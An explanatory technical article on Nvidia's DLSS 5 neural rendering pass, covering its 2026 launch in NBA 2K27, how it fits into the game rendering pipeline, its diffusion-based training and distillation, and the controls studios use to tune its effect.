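# Nvidia DLSS 5: how it works, what it costs and how to judge it

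## What Nvidia released in September 2026

DLSS 5 is an AI model that alters the lighting and materials in a video game's picture just before it reaches the screen. Nvidia, the American company behind most of the graphics cards in gaming PCs, released it on 3 September 2026 in a single game, the basketball simulation NBA 2K27. DLSS stands for Deep Learning Super Sampling, a name Nvidia has used since 2018 for a growing set of AI features for game graphics. Most of the older features make games run faster, but DLSS 5 slows them down to produce a picture that Nvidia describes as closer to film.

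Nvidia calls the new step 3D-Guided Neural Rendering. A plainer name is the neural rendering pass, since graphics programmers call each round of work on a frame a pass. In practice, the 5 in DLSS 5 refers to this step. The other DLSS features keep the number 4.5, and a game can use them with or without the new pass.

### One game, one driver, one generation of cards

The release came at 9 pm Pacific Time on 3 September. That was 6 am on 4 September in Berlin and 1 pm in Seoul, which is why press reports give different dates for the same launch. Club386's *Nvidia DLSS 5 release date is now official* (2026) gives 3 September, while Inven Global's *Innovation or AI Slop?*, a report for Korean readers, gives 4 September.

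NBA 2K27, developed by Visual Concepts and published by 2K, went on general sale the same day. It was the only game with official support at launch, according to KitGuru's *DLSS 5 launches this week starting with NBA 2K27*. The choice was a surprise because it was not among the fifteen games Nvidia had named in March.

Players also needed a new driver, the software that Windows and the game use to operate the graphics card. Nvidia lists the version as Game Ready Driver 616.64 in its release-day notes. After installing it, players can turn "DLSS Neural Rendering" on or off in the game's video settings, while the studio controls the finer settings.

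The switch works only on the GeForce RTX 50 Series, the desktop and laptop graphics cards that Nvidia launched in 2025. People without such a card can rent one through GeForce NOW, a service that runs the game in a data centre and streams the picture to the subscriber's PC, Mac, phone or television. Nvidia limited DLSS 5 on GeForce NOW to Ultimate members whose sessions run on RTX 5080-class graphics in regions where Nvidia itself operates the service.

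### How a game draws a frame

A video game has to compute each picture, or frame, during play because the player may turn the camera or pass the ball at any moment. The game engine is the part of the program that does this.

Every athlete, ball and seat in the arena is a mesh of triangles. The engine first calculates where each mesh is and which pixels each triangle covers. It also has a record of where everything was in the previous frame, so it can calculate how far each pixel has moved since then. Nearly every DLSS feature relies on these measurements, which are called motion vectors.

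Next the engine applies materials, the images and numbers artists have given each surface to describe its colour, its roughness and whether it behaves like metal, cloth or skin. Many engines store the results in a set of images called the G-buffer, which holds each pixel's base colour, surface direction, depth and similar data. The engine uses this data to compute the lighting, or how much light each visible point sends towards the camera, including shadows and reflections. Faster methods approximate the lighting. Ray tracing follows rays of light through the scene, and path tracing follows them through many bounces, which looks better and takes longer. Finally, the engine adjusts brightness and colour, smooths jagged edges, draws the scoreboard on top and sends the finished image to the display.

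All of this has to fit into the frame time, which is the time available for one frame: 16.7 milliseconds at 60 frames per second, or 8.3 at 120. A 4K picture has about 8.3 million pixels (3840 by 2160), so at 60 frames per second a chip that processed them one at a time would have two billionths of a second for each. Graphics cards therefore work on thousands of pixels at once. When a frame is late, the screen usually shows the previous one again and the motion stutters.

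A film studio has no such deadline. Its computers can work on a frame overnight, because the audience will see it months later and cannot move the camera. The studio can therefore follow a very large number of light paths for every pixel, through hair modelled strand by strand and skin modelled in layers. Nvidia's March announcement put the time for a photorealistic film frame at minutes to hours, and its September launch article put it at hours or even days. Neither figure refers to a particular film, so they give only a rough range. Even one hour per frame is about 216,000 times what a game has at 60 frames per second. Nvidia estimates that the computing power of its GeForce cards has grown 375,000-fold over their whole history, so closing the gap by computing power alone would take another increase of the same order.

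In the launch article, Nvidia also raises a second problem that more speed would not solve. Studios simplify the scene itself so that it will run on a player's graphics card. They replace strands of hair with simpler shapes and simplify skin until it loses its depth. Even an engine that could trace an infinite number of rays would light such a scene perfectly without restoring the missing detail. The case for DLSS 5 rests on this argument, which also separates DLSS 5 from earlier features.

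### The earlier DLSS features

Super Resolution is the oldest and most widely used DLSS feature. It takes a frame drawn at a low resolution (the render resolution), along with motion vectors and information from earlier frames, and produces a frame at the higher resolution sent to the display (the output resolution). In Performance mode, the engine draws at half the output width and half the height, so a 4K frame starts as 1920 by 1080 pixels, a quarter of the total. Much of the missing detail comes from earlier frames. The engine shifts its sampling points slightly each frame, and the neural network uses the motion vectors to line up the old samples with the new ones.

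Each new version of the network has used more computation to get a better picture from the same samples. The version released with the RTX 50 cards replaced the older convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network also used in chatbots. For DLSS 4.5, Nvidia (2026) introduced a second transformer that uses five times as much computation as the first, and made it available in over 400 games. Nvidia's judgement of its own product is that Performance mode now equals, and sometimes beats, a picture drawn at full resolution.

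DLAA, short for Deep Learning Anti-Aliasing, uses the same approach without enlarging the image. It takes a full-resolution frame and produces one of the same size with smoother edges and less flicker. The engine still draws every pixel and DLAA adds some processing, so the frame rate drops slightly.

Ray Reconstruction removes the noise that ray tracing leaves in an image. A game has time to trace only a few rays per pixel, so the lighting comes out speckled. The feature combines this noisy lighting with motion vectors and surface data from the engine to produce a clean image. Before it existed, programmers wrote and tuned separate noise filters by hand for shadows, reflections and other effects. NVIDIA's *Gamescom 2026* (2026) announced the latest version of Ray Reconstruction for 30 games in late August, shortly before DLSS 5 came out. Nvidia does not list Ray Reconstruction among the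 features of NBA 2K27, although the game has ray-traced reflections.

Frame generation uses two successive frames from the engine, along with motion vectors and depth, to create a new frame between them. Multi Frame Generation inserts several. At its highest setting, 6X, it adds five AI-made frames for every one the engine draws. A dynamic version, which NBA 2K27 uses, adjusts the multiplier as the load changes. Motion looks smoother, but the game does not react any faster, because the inserted frames reflect no new player input and the engine's latest frame must wait until they have been shown. Nvidia therefore pairs the feature with Reflex, a separate technology that shortens the delay between a button press and its result on the display.

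Nvidia often says in its publicity that AI draws 23 of every 24 pixels on the screen, a figure that comes from combining these features. With Super Resolution in Performance mode, the engine draws one pixel in four, and with frame generation at 6X, it draws one frame in six, so it draws one pixel in 24 overall. The figure describes the most extreme combination of settings and predates DLSS 5, which does not contribute to it.

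### Where DLSS 5 departs from them

The older features rebuild the engine's frames or generate more of them, and each has a correct result, at least in principle. Super Resolution should produce the frame the engine would have drawn at full resolution, Ray Reconstruction the frame it would have drawn with thousands of rays per pixel, and frame generation the frame it would have drawn at that instant. Anyone with enough time could render those frames and measure the difference.

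The neural rendering pass has no such target. It takes in the colours of a finished frame and the motion vectors, and outputs the same scene with lighting and material detail that the engine did not draw. Nvidia's examples from NBA 2K27 include light shining through the players' ears, tighter shadows where a jersey collar meets the neck, and warmer skin under the arena lamps. The warmer skin is an effect of subsurface scattering, in which light enters the skin, spreads inside it and comes out elsewhere. If the studio's scene lacked the data for these effects, more rendering time would not have produced them. They come from what the model learned in training about how such things usually look.

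Two outside publications drew much the same distinction. The visual-effects trade site fxguide, in *NVIDIA’s new real-time neural rendering with DLSS 5* (2026), took the view that the technology changes how images are created, not just how fast. The technology site tbreak also distinguished the new feature from upscaling, frame generation and the cleaning of ray-traced images. Inven Global, however, introduced DLSS 5 as an upscaling technology. The DLSS name makes that mistake easy, but the new pass does not enlarge the image.

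The distinction is not quite that clean, because Super Resolution also has to guess where it has no samples. Nvidia would add that DLSS 5 also restores something, the picture artists had in mind before the frame-time budget forced them to cut it back. That may be true of a particular ear or head of hair. But a frame's colours and motion vectors contain no record of what the artists left out, so the model can only supply plausible detail. The studio has to check whether that detail matches what the artists wanted.

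DLSS 5 also differs in its effect on speed. Super Resolution reduces the engine's work, and frame generation adds frames with little computation. DLSS 5 adds milliseconds to each frame it processes, on top of the time the engine has already used. Schilling (2026), in *Where Winds Meet im Kurztest*, a short test of a later DLSS 5 game for the German site Hardwareluxx, found better graphics but a massive drop in performance.

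Switching on DLSS 5 lowers the frame rate for someone who already plays with the older DLSS features, but Nvidia's launch charts can easily give the opposite impression. They show NBA 2K27 in 4K at up to 370 frames per second with DLSS "on", using an RTX 5090, the fastest card in the range. That result includes Super Resolution and Multi Frame Generation, which raise the frame rate by far more than the neural rendering pass lowers it. Club386 warned readers to check the small print for this reason.

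### Chronology

- **16 March 2026:** Nvidia (2026) announced DLSS 5 for the autumn and gave the first showing at GTC, its own conference, on a PC with two RTX 5090 cards.
- **20 July 2026:** Edward Liu, who directs applied deep learning research at Nvidia, presented the technique at the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH in Los Angeles, as Nvidia reported that day.
- **Late August 2026:** A DLSS 5 file leaked through the early-access version of NBA 2K27, and hobbyists soon had it running in other games, as KitGuru and Club386 reported.
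- **3 September 2026:** Nvidia released DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 at 9 pm Pacific Time.
- **16 October 2026:** This was the date for a faster model in NBA 2K27, according to NVIDIA's *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark* (2026); the tests in TechSpot's *DLSS 5 Just Got a Lot Faster, but Is It Worth Using?* showed nearly double the speed.
- **5 November 2026:** The role-playing game Hogwarts Legacy received its update, the subject of GAMINGbible's *Hogwarts Legacy drops surprise free update* (2026).
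- **12 November 2026:** DLSS 5 was now in the free vehicle-combat game War Thunder, reported Słomski (2026), in *DLSS 5 już w darmowym War Thunder. Teraz działa 10 razy szybciej*.
- **24 November 2026:** Nvidia announced that the martial-arts game Where Winds Meet had DLSS 5, according to VideoGamers' *Élesedett a DLSS 5 a Where Winds Meetben* (2026).

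## How DLSS 5 changes a game frame

The neural rendering pass only changes the colours of pixels in a frame that the engine has already drawn. It cannot trace more rays or refine a mesh.

### The order of steps

When NBA 2K27 runs on a 4K screen with Super Resolution in Performance mode and frame generation at 6X, the engine draws the court with a quarter of the screen's pixels. Super Resolution then enlarges the picture to 4K. The neural rendering pass changes the lighting and material detail in the enlarged frame without changing its size. Frame generation then makes five extra frames to go between this frame and the previous one, and the display shows them all in sequence.

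*Nvidia shows off DLSS 5 with three AI modes* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), a report on the SIGGRAPH talk, places the DLSS 5 pass after upscaling. This is consistent with Nvidia's description of the pass as the final rendering stage of the pipeline. Neither statement establishes whether frame generation runs before or after the pass.

The DLSS 5 pass is much more likely to run before frame generation than after it. Nvidia's figure for the RTX 5090 in 4K is 370 frames per second, which Peddie, in *DLSS 5 moves AI into rendering*, divided by the frame-generation multiplier of six to get roughly 62 frames per second from the engine. If the pass runs before frame generation, it shares about 16 milliseconds per frame with the engine and Super Resolution. If it ran afterwards, it would have to process all 370 frames each second, in under 3 milliseconds each, and five out of six would lack motion vectors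 from the engine because the engine never drew those frames.

Lowering the render resolution reduces the engine's work but not the work of the DLSS 5 pass, which still receives all 8.3 million pixels of a 4K frame.

### What diffusion training does

NVIDIA's *DLSS 5*, an undated research summary, describes the network as a "one-step pixel-space diffusion model". The launch material adds the word "transformer", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms DLSS 5's official release date*.

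A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged pictures. The training program takes a picture, mixes random noise into it and has the network estimate what the picture was. In one common version the mixture is

noisy picture = (1 − t) × clean picture + t × noise

where t lies between 0 and 1. At t = 0.1 the picture looks grainy, and at t = 1 nothing of it remains. For each training example the program picks a picture, a value of t and fresh noise, and then scores the network's estimate:

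error = average over all pixels of (estimate − clean picture)²

Training adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error and repeats this very many times. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which made the method popular, Ho, Jain and Abbeel had the network estimate the noise instead of the picture. The two are closely related, since the picture can be worked out from the mixture and the noise.

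To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, moves part of the way towards the network's estimate, then repeats this with a new estimate, often dozens of times. It needs so many steps because the squared error is smallest when the estimate is the average of all the pictures that could lie behind the noise. At the start, almost any picture could lie behind it, and their average is a blur. Each step rules out some pictures, so the next estimate is sharper.

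The network also needs an input that determines what the picture shows, called a condition, both in training and in use. An ordinary image generator uses a line of text as the condition, while DLSS 5 mainly uses the game's own frame. The network therefore learns how a picture with a given layout, people and lighting tends to look, which is a far narrower problem than inventing a picture from a sentence.

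DLSS 5 is a generative model. The game frame tightly constrains the result, but the model generates what it adds. Nvidia uses the term in the full title of its summary, *DLSS 5: Generative Neural Rendering*, though TweakTown's *DLSS 5 was trained to 'preserve artistic intent'* denies that the model is generative.

Training also needs target pictures, which are hard to get because nobody can photograph a game scene. Some researchers render each scene twice instead. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), for example, describes a rendering model trained on matched pairs from Unreal Engine 5 to turn crude game images into detailed ones. Such pairs provide a correct value for every pixel, but they limit the model to what a renderer can draw, and Nvidia wants to go beyond that. Nvidia's summary says the model's knowledge of appearance comes from "real-world visual data", but it doesn't explain how Nvidia matched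 that data to game frames.

### Why pixels, and why a transformer

Many image generators run diffusion on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. A separate network first makes the latent, commonly shrinking the picture by a factor of eight in each direction, so that 64 pixels become one cell. After diffusion, a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Working on the latent saves a great deal of computation, but the decoder has to rebuild fine detail, so small lettering or the seam of a ball may come back slightly different.

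Someone who generates a picture from text will rarely notice when compression alters small details, because there is no original to compare it with. In a game, the studio has already made the original, so a model that changes the lettering on a jersey has damaged the studio's work. A pixel-space model skips the compression, so it can in principle leave such details unchanged. Nvidia's stated reason for the design is high resolution at real-time speed. The benefit to fine detail is an inference from how models with and without compression work.

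The transformer cuts the frame into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers. At every layer, it combines each list with those of other squares, an operation called attention. A convolutional network, the older type, combines only near neighbours at each layer. Attention lets the network directly use information about a bright lamp on the left of the frame when it processes a patch of cheek on the right, which is useful in a model that mainly handles lighting.

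Attention also takes a lot of computation. A 4K frame divided into squares of 16 by 16 pixels has 240 columns and 135 rows, or 32,400 squares. If every square draws on every other, one layer must process more than a billion pairs. Designers of fast models usually limit attention to smaller regions or use larger squares. Nvidia's summary doesn't give the square size, number of layers or attention pattern, so this figure only illustrates the scale of the problem.

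Nvidia has said more about what the network can recognise. TweakTown's list includes faces, silhouettes, clothing, metal, wood, fabric, the direction of the light, camera placement and mood. In Zorah, an Nvidia demonstration scene, the model identified a table, a barrel and roses. Recognition matters because light behaves differently in a rose petal than in a barrel, even where both are the same colour on screen.

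### Making a large model small

Nvidia names three engineering problems in making such a model work in a playable game: staying faithful to the artists' work, keeping the picture steady from one frame to the next, and running in milliseconds.

Another research team decided against a generative model because its repeated steps were too hard to fit into the time a game allows. *Neural Image Space Tessellation effect* (February 2026) presents the team's network, which smooths the angular outlines of simple 3D game models.

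Those who did try fell short of 4K. *Matrix-Game 4.0* lists one such system, AlayaRenderer-Flash, at 31.5 frames per second and 832 by 448 pixels on an H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The system generates frames from the G-buffer in four steps. Running at 4K and 60 frames per second would take about 42 times the throughput, because each frame has 22 times as many pixels and the frame rate is nearly double. DLSS 5 also has to share its chip with the game.

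Nvidia trained a small model for DLSS 5 from a large one. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Launches Thursday With NBA 2K27, Here’s What To Expect* (2026), Edward Liu said at SIGGRAPH that DLSS 5 inherited broad knowledge of the world from a much larger model. HotHardware describes the result as a highly specialised version of a video generator, which can no longer make pictures from text. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Gives Developers More Control Over Neural Rendering* (2026) likewise reports that Nvidia compressed the knowledge of larger networks into one that needs a single step.

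Researchers call this kind of training distillation. A large, slow network, the teacher, produces finished pictures, and a small one, the student, learns to reach a comparable result in fewer steps. If the student went from noise to picture in one step and learned only from the squared error above, it would produce the blurred average. For a given frame and starting noise, the teacher produces one sharp picture, which the student can learn to match instead. Some methods add another network that learns to tell the student's pictures from real ones, and penalise the student when that network succeeds. Nvidia's summary and the reports on the talk don't make clear which of these methods it used.

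The savings from fewer steps and less computation per step multiply. If a teacher needs 30 steps and the student needs one, and the student's step takes a twentieth of the computation, the student does 1/600 of the teacher's computation. These numbers are invented but realistic. The narrow task also helps, since the student never has to compose a scene.

The file that leaked in August gives a rough idea of the actual network's size. TechSpot reported that it takes up 158 MB, so it could hold at most 158 million parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, if each takes one byte. The true number could be lower because the file also contains program code, or higher because Nvidia may store some parameters in less than a byte. HotHardware reported that hobbyists found seven presets in the file, and it is unclear whether these share one network. For comparison, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Edge, a model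 for robots also built to run in real time on local hardware, has 4 billion parameters.

Even after distillation, the March version needed a second graphics card. Nvidia says it moved to one card by making the system five times faster over the next six months, through changes to the network and a more efficient pipeline around it.

### What the model receives

Accounts conflict on whether DLSS 5 receives the G-buffer, which stores the base colour of each surface without lighting. A dark band under a character's chin, for example, could be a shadow, a beard or a tattoo. The G-buffer would resolve much of this ambiguity, while a model given only the finished frame has to infer the answer.

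In March, Jacob Freeman of Nvidia told the YouTuber Daniel Owen by email that "DLSS 5 takes a 2D frame plus motion vectors as input," according to PC Gamer's *I really thought Nvidia's DLSS 5 was going to be smarter*. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia clarifies DLSS 5 infers on 2D screencaps plus motion vectors* reports that Freeman also said the model infers materials from the frame and does not read the engine's material settings.

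By September, accounts of the model's inputs had become less clear. HotHardware wrote that the model can take many other inputs, "including what seems like the entire G-Buffer", and listed base colour, surface direction, depth, roughness and metalness. Peddie lists the same items in the same order, so the two accounts may not be independent. Digital Citizen mentions surface direction, lighting data and "other buffers", but doesn't distinguish between inputs used in training and those used during play.

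Nvidia's launch article is unclear about what data the network receives. It describes the frame as coming "complete with" geometry, textures and lighting buffers, but a caption lists only colour and motion vectors as input, and the text explains that the network learned in training to recognise base colour, lighting and surface direction. The research summary is the most exact source, listing four inputs for a running game: the current frame, the motion vectors, a state carried over from earlier frames, and the studio's values for artistic direction. It mentions scene data from the renderer only under training, where Nvidia used it to check that the output remained consistent with the scene.

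ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI-DLSS5-NR* (2026) describes an unofficial hobbyist add-on that loads Nvidia's DLSS 5 file into ComfyUI, a program for AI image work. The add-on accepts a single still image, with no game running and therefore no G-buffer. The model can therefore run without this extra data, but it might still use the data when a game supplies it.

The evidence therefore favours the shorter list.

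| Data | In a running game | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of the frame | Input | Input |
| Motion vectors | Input | Not specified, but almost certainly input |
| State from earlier frames | Input | Not specified, but almost certainly input |
| Artistic-direction values | Input | Not specified |
| Base colour, lighting, surface direction | Inferred from the frame | The network learned to recognise them |
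| Depth, roughness, metalness | Input according to HotHardware and Peddie; absent from Nvidia's list | Not named by Nvidia |

Published research makes it credible that a network can recover surface data from a picture. *DiffusionRenderer* (2025), by Ruofan Liang and colleagues, several of them at Nvidia, uses video diffusion models both to recover surface data from a picture and to draw a picture from surface data. *RGBX-Next* (2026) continues that line of work. But when these systems draw a picture, they start from the G-buffer, as does *FrameDiffuser* (2025). The research makes HotHardware's reading plausible but doesn't confirm it, because none of these systems is DLSS 5.

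The guidance in "3D-Guided Neural Rendering" comes from motion vectors, which the engine computes from its 3D scene, and from the scene data used in training. The model receives no meshes during play. Nvidia also confirmed to Owen that the model is limited to screen space, meaning what is visible in the frame. If a lamp is behind the camera, the model's only information about it is the light it casts on objects in view.

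### Same input, same output

An ordinary diffusion model gives a different picture each time because it starts from different random noise. Nvidia's launch article gives the example of one text prompt producing ten different results. An artist can choose the best of the ten, but a game immediately shows whatever the model produces. Nvidia therefore made DLSS 5 deterministic, so that identical input frames give consistent output. Designers can make a diffusion model deterministic by using the same noise every time or none at all, but Nvidia does not specify its method in the article or the summary.

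"Identical input" includes the state carried over from earlier frames. If one player stands still in front of a character and another swings the camera round to the same view, the engine may draw the same frame for both while the carried-over state differs. The two results could then differ slightly without breaking Nvidia's promise.

Deterministic output can still be inaccurate, as it would be if a program turned every jersey green. With Super Resolution, a full-resolution frame provides the correct values, so if a pixel should have a brightness of 0.50 and the network produces 0.47, the error is 0.03. For the glow in an ear whose thickness the studio never modelled, there is no correct value to measure against. Nvidia makes the same distinction in its summary, calling DLSS 5 the first DLSS technology that does not reconstruct a more computationally demanding reference picture.

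NBA 2K27 comes closer to having a reference than most games because its players are real people who have been photographed, while invented characters have no photographs. But no photograph matches the game's camera, pose and lighting at a given instant.

Nvidia can check whether the output still depicts the same scene, which the summary calls consistency supervision. A plausible version would estimate base colour and surface direction from the generated picture, compare them with the engine's records and penalise the network for differences. This would catch a nose that had moved but probably miss one that was slightly too shiny. The check constrains shape and base colour more than the lighting that DLSS 5 is designed to change.

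Liu said at SIGGRAPH that ten generative models given the same picture will produce ten different results, according to *DLSS-5-Settings*, Timm's report for the German site ComputerBase. This can happen even if each model is deterministic. DLSS 5 offers studios three models with different training data, which produce three different pictures from the same frame. Nvidia lets the artist choose between them, which is sensible when no measurement can determine which model to use.

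Liu also promised that a scar would never vanish from a character's face, although it might look more realistic. Nvidia trained the model to preserve such details, but training does not guarantee that it will do so in every frame. The March images had already shown larger changes. Thacker (2026), in *NVIDIA unveils DLSS 5*, noticed that folds in footballers' shirts and figures in the crowd had moved. Those images came from an early version, so they are poor evidence about the current one. They do show how determinism differs from preserving the scene, because a deterministic model with that fault would move the same folds every time.

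### One frame in, one frame out

Video generators keep their pictures steady by producing a group of frames together, so that each frame is consistent with those before and after it. Games cannot use this method because eight frames at 60 per second take 133 milliseconds, and the player would feel that delay in every button press. The later frames also depend on buttons the player has not pressed yet.

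If the network treated each frame as a separate picture, small differences between frames would become visible. For example, it might place a highlight on a wet forehead a pixel further left in one frame and make it a little brighter in the next. Either frame would look fine as a screenshot, but the forehead would shimmer at 60 frames per second.

DLSS 5 takes in one new frame and returns one finished frame, but the carried state described in the research summary also gives it a memory, which passes information forward to the next frame. Nvidia calls this process causal, meaning that it uses the present and the past but never the future. HotHardware and Peddie, however, both describe DLSS 5 as processing each frame separately, and Nvidia's phrase "one-frame-in, one-frame-out" is easy to read that way.

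Motion vectors let the network match stored information to the current frame. If a player's cheek moves from pixel column 1,000 in the last frame to column 1,012 in this one, the motion vector records the 12-pixel shift, so the stored information about the cheek can move with it. The game engine already has this motion data. Without it, the network would have to work out the motion by comparing frames, which takes time and goes wrong on plain surfaces.

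The method shares some limitations with older DLSS features. When a player runs past the crowd, spectators who were hidden a moment earlier come into view, and the memory contains no data on them. Reflections and shadows can also move differently from the surfaces they fall on, but motion vectors usually follow the surface.

When a model's memory includes its own earlier output, a slight colour error can grow from frame to frame, which researchers call drift. *RGBX-Next* reports that in tests on recovering surface data from video, a longer memory kept colours more accurate but did not stop the drift. Stable results over hundreds of frames required a combination of techniques, including self forcing, in which the model trains on its own earlier output. At 60 frames per second, a game shows 600 frames in ten seconds and 216,000 in an hour.

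DLSS 5 has an easier task in one respect, because the engine supplies a new, correct frame each time, which helps keep the result close to the scene. Nvidia claims to have eliminated shimmer and drift. In its summary, however, it gives no figures for this and says only that it trained the model for frame-to-frame stability. Peddie rightly calls motion the critical test, since even a convincing screenshot can't show whether the image shimmers or drifts.

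### Why a better-lit frame gives a better result

When Notebookcheck learned that the model works only from the visible frame, it asked why anyone would still switch on ray tracing. Ray tracing changes the pixel colours in that frame, so the model receives its effects without needing the rays themselves. Examples include a red tint on a white sock beside a red floor, or a shadow that points away from a lamp outside the picture.

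Accurate lighting in the input frame narrows down what the scene can be like. Under crude lighting, a face looks much the same whether the main lamp is high on the left or straight ahead, so the model has to settle on something typical. A ray-traced shadow on one side of the nose rules out a lamp straight ahead. Nvidia reports that ray-traced or path-traced input yields "dramatically more-accurate results". Without a reference picture, accuracy can only mean agreement with the light in the engine's scene, but in that sense the claim is reasonable. HotHardware likewise argues that the model depends more on a good starting frame because it has no correct picture to match.

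The model is also limited by its input. Peddie points out that a low-resolution texture remains a low-resolution source and simple geometry remains simple. The model can't turn an incomplete reflection into a physically correct one either. If a mirror should show a door behind the camera but the engine hasn't drawn it, the model can at best make one up.

**Contact shadows** suit the method best. These are the thin dark lines where two surfaces meet or nearly meet, such as a collar and a neck. Engines often miss them because a common technique stores shadows in an image too coarse to capture a gap of a few millimetres. Programmers also shift those shadows slightly to avoid speckling, which can detach them from the object that casts them. Nvidia's examples include the area beneath Tyrese Haliburton's nose and chin, the folds of his arm sleeve, and the headband of a ramen chef in a demonstration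 scene. Both surfaces are visible in each example, so the model has most of the information it needs, but it still has to estimate the depth of the gap from the picture.

**Skin** requires more guesswork. In subsurface scattering, red light travels furthest beneath the surface, so the edge of a shadow on skin is soft and slightly red, and a thin part such as an ear glows when a lamp is behind it. To compute this, an engine needs data on the ear's thickness and how its layers absorb light. DLSS 5 works without that data, using the picture of the ear, signs of a light behind it and what it learned from other ears in similar light. The result may look natural but still be wrong for that ear. If the artist has given a character unusual skin, such as a robot's silicone face, the model may have little information about the material and could treat it as ordinary skin.

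**Hair** is harder still, because the engine has discarded its shape as well as the light. The strands are often replaced with flat strips that have a picture of hair on them. Real strands let some light through and reflect the rest at several angles, which gives backlit hair its bright rim. The model can recognise hair with a light behind it and add the rim. To make the rim convincing, it must also suggest separate strands, but the frame doesn't record where they should be. Owen noticed in March that a man in the space game Starfield seemed to have gained hair at his left temple. Nvidia replied that the underlying geometry was unchanged. That is true of the mesh, which the pass never touches, but changing the pixels can still make the hair look different to the player.

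## How a studio adds DLSS 5 and controls its effect

A studio's programmers first have to connect DLSS 5 to the game. If the studio then dislikes what DLSS 5 does to a character's hairline, it can try another of Nvidia's models, weaken the effect, or switch it off for that part of the picture, but it can't correct the hairline directly.

### Connecting it to the engine

Nvidia offers a plugin for games built on Unreal Engine 5, a widely used commercial engine. Studios with their own engine use Streamline, the open-source framework that also connects games to the older DLSS features.

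According to Nvidia's guidance for DLSS 3, programmers using Streamline have to identify the images a feature needs, such as motion vectors and depth, and trigger the feature at the right point in the frame. They also have to track what the graphics card is doing with each image, because a feature that reads an image while the engine is still writing it will get invalid data. For DLSS 4, Nvidia told them to check the digital signatures on a Streamline file before loading it, to guard against altered copies.

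A game with Super Resolution already supplies motion vectors, so much of this work is done. Everstone Studio, which makes Where Winds Meet, had kept its Streamline integration up to date and called the move to DLSS 5 smooth in an interview that Nvidia (2026) published in November. The Unreal plugin needs even less programming. For the DLSS 3 version, Nvidia recommended Blueprint scripts, which developers build by connecting boxes with lines on the screen. The plugin suits a small team, while Streamline gives a studio with its own engine more control over when the pass runs during each frame.

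Because of that position, War Thunder's developer, Gaijin Entertainment, had to adapt how the game's engine handles colour, according to NVIDIA's *What's New for Game Developers* (2026). The engine calculates light in linear HDR, in which doubling a value doubles the light and the sun can be far brighter than white paper. Gaijin converts the frame to sRGB, the standard encoding for ordinary screens, runs DLSS 5, and converts the result back. A grey surface that reflects 18% as much light as a white one has the value 0.18 in linear form but about 0.46 in sRGB, so a model made for one encoding and given the other would receive a picture that looks much too dark or too pale.

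The conversion must also be reversible. If it cut off everything brighter than white, the sun and a bright cloud would come back equally bright.

Gaijin runs DLSS 5 before post-processing (finishing effects such as glare and blur) and before the engine draws the interface. Some work on the picture can therefore still follow DLSS 5, even though Nvidia calls it the final rendering stage. Drawing the interface afterward protects it, since the model might add shading to the speedometer and crosshair if it received them as part of the scene.

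Mistakes at this stage look different from the effects of poor artistic settings. Wrong motion vectors would typically leave smears behind moving objects, and a wrong colour encoding would spoil the whole frame. The studio can't fix either problem by changing the intensity setting.

### Choosing a model

At SIGGRAPH in July, Nvidia labelled its three models A, B and C (TechSpot, 2026). Descriptions of how their images differ are vague. Tom's Hardware mentioned different levels of detail, while HotHardware mentioned slightly different looks for different types of scene. In practice, a studio has to try all three on its own game.

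The simplest choice is to use one model throughout the game, which keeps characters looking the same everywhere and gives artists only one model to check. But a model that handles leaves well may handle a candlelit face less well, so Nvidia lets studios use one model for dense outdoor foliage and another for dramatic interiors. Studios can also use separate models for play and for cutscenes, the short films between stretches of play.

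The game can switch models while it runs. A camera cut would hide the change, but if the player walks from a forest into a house without a cut, the skin on the character's hands might visibly change at the door. A hero who looks noticeably older or paler in cutscenes than in play is another sign of a bad choice of models.

It is less clear whether a studio can use two models within one frame. Club386's *Nvidia unveils DLSS 5 game developer controls, stressing it respects artistic intent* says studios can choose a model for each object and character, whereas Nvidia's launch article mentions only whole games, scenes and cutscenes. Using two models would presumably mean running two networks on the same frame, which would take close to twice the computation. For anyone planning a game, it is safer to assume that the choice is made by scene.

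### Setting structure and tone

DLSS 5 originally had a single control for the strength of its effect. In March, PCGamesN's *Nvidia admits DLSS 5 is just a 2D AI filter* reported that this control, "intensity", set the mix of the engine's picture and the enhanced one, and that colour grading had a separate control. A studio that wanted the new contact shadows at full strength would also have got the new lighting at full strength, and would then have had to use colour grading to restore the original colours.

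The release version divides the effect by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour changes across the picture. A thin shadow under a collar has a high spatial frequency because it goes from light to dark and back within a few pixels. The warm cast of an arena lamp has a low one because it changes over hundreds of pixels. Structure intensity controls the fine changes (contact shadows, reflections, shading in creases and subsurface scattering), and tone intensity controls broad light and colour.

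A simple way to make such a division is to subtract the engine's frame from the model's, which leaves only what the model changed. Blurring that difference gives the broad change, and whatever the blur removed is the fine change. The studio's two settings then scale the parts separately:

result = engine frame + structure × fine change + tone × broad change

For example, five neighbouring pixels on a neck might all have a brightness of 0.50 in the engine's frame. The model darkens the middle pixel to 0.40, where the collar casts a shadow, and brightens the other four to 0.60. The average change is +0.06, which serves here as the broad part of the change.

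| Setting | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine frame | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Structure 1, tone 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Structure 1, tone 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Structure 0.5, tone 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Structure 0, tone 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

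With tone set to zero, the neck keeps its overall brightness but still gains a shadow. Nvidia promises "the exact colors from the rendered frame" at that setting, but in this example that is true only of the neck as a whole, not of each pixel. To keep every pixel as the engine rendered it, the studio would have to set structure to zero too, or mask the area.

This arithmetic only illustrates the principle, because Nvidia hasn't published its formula. The Nvidia research summary lists "artistic-direction values" among the model's inputs, so the settings may change what the network generates instead of mixing two finished pictures. In that case, half the structure intensity might not give exactly half the shadow.

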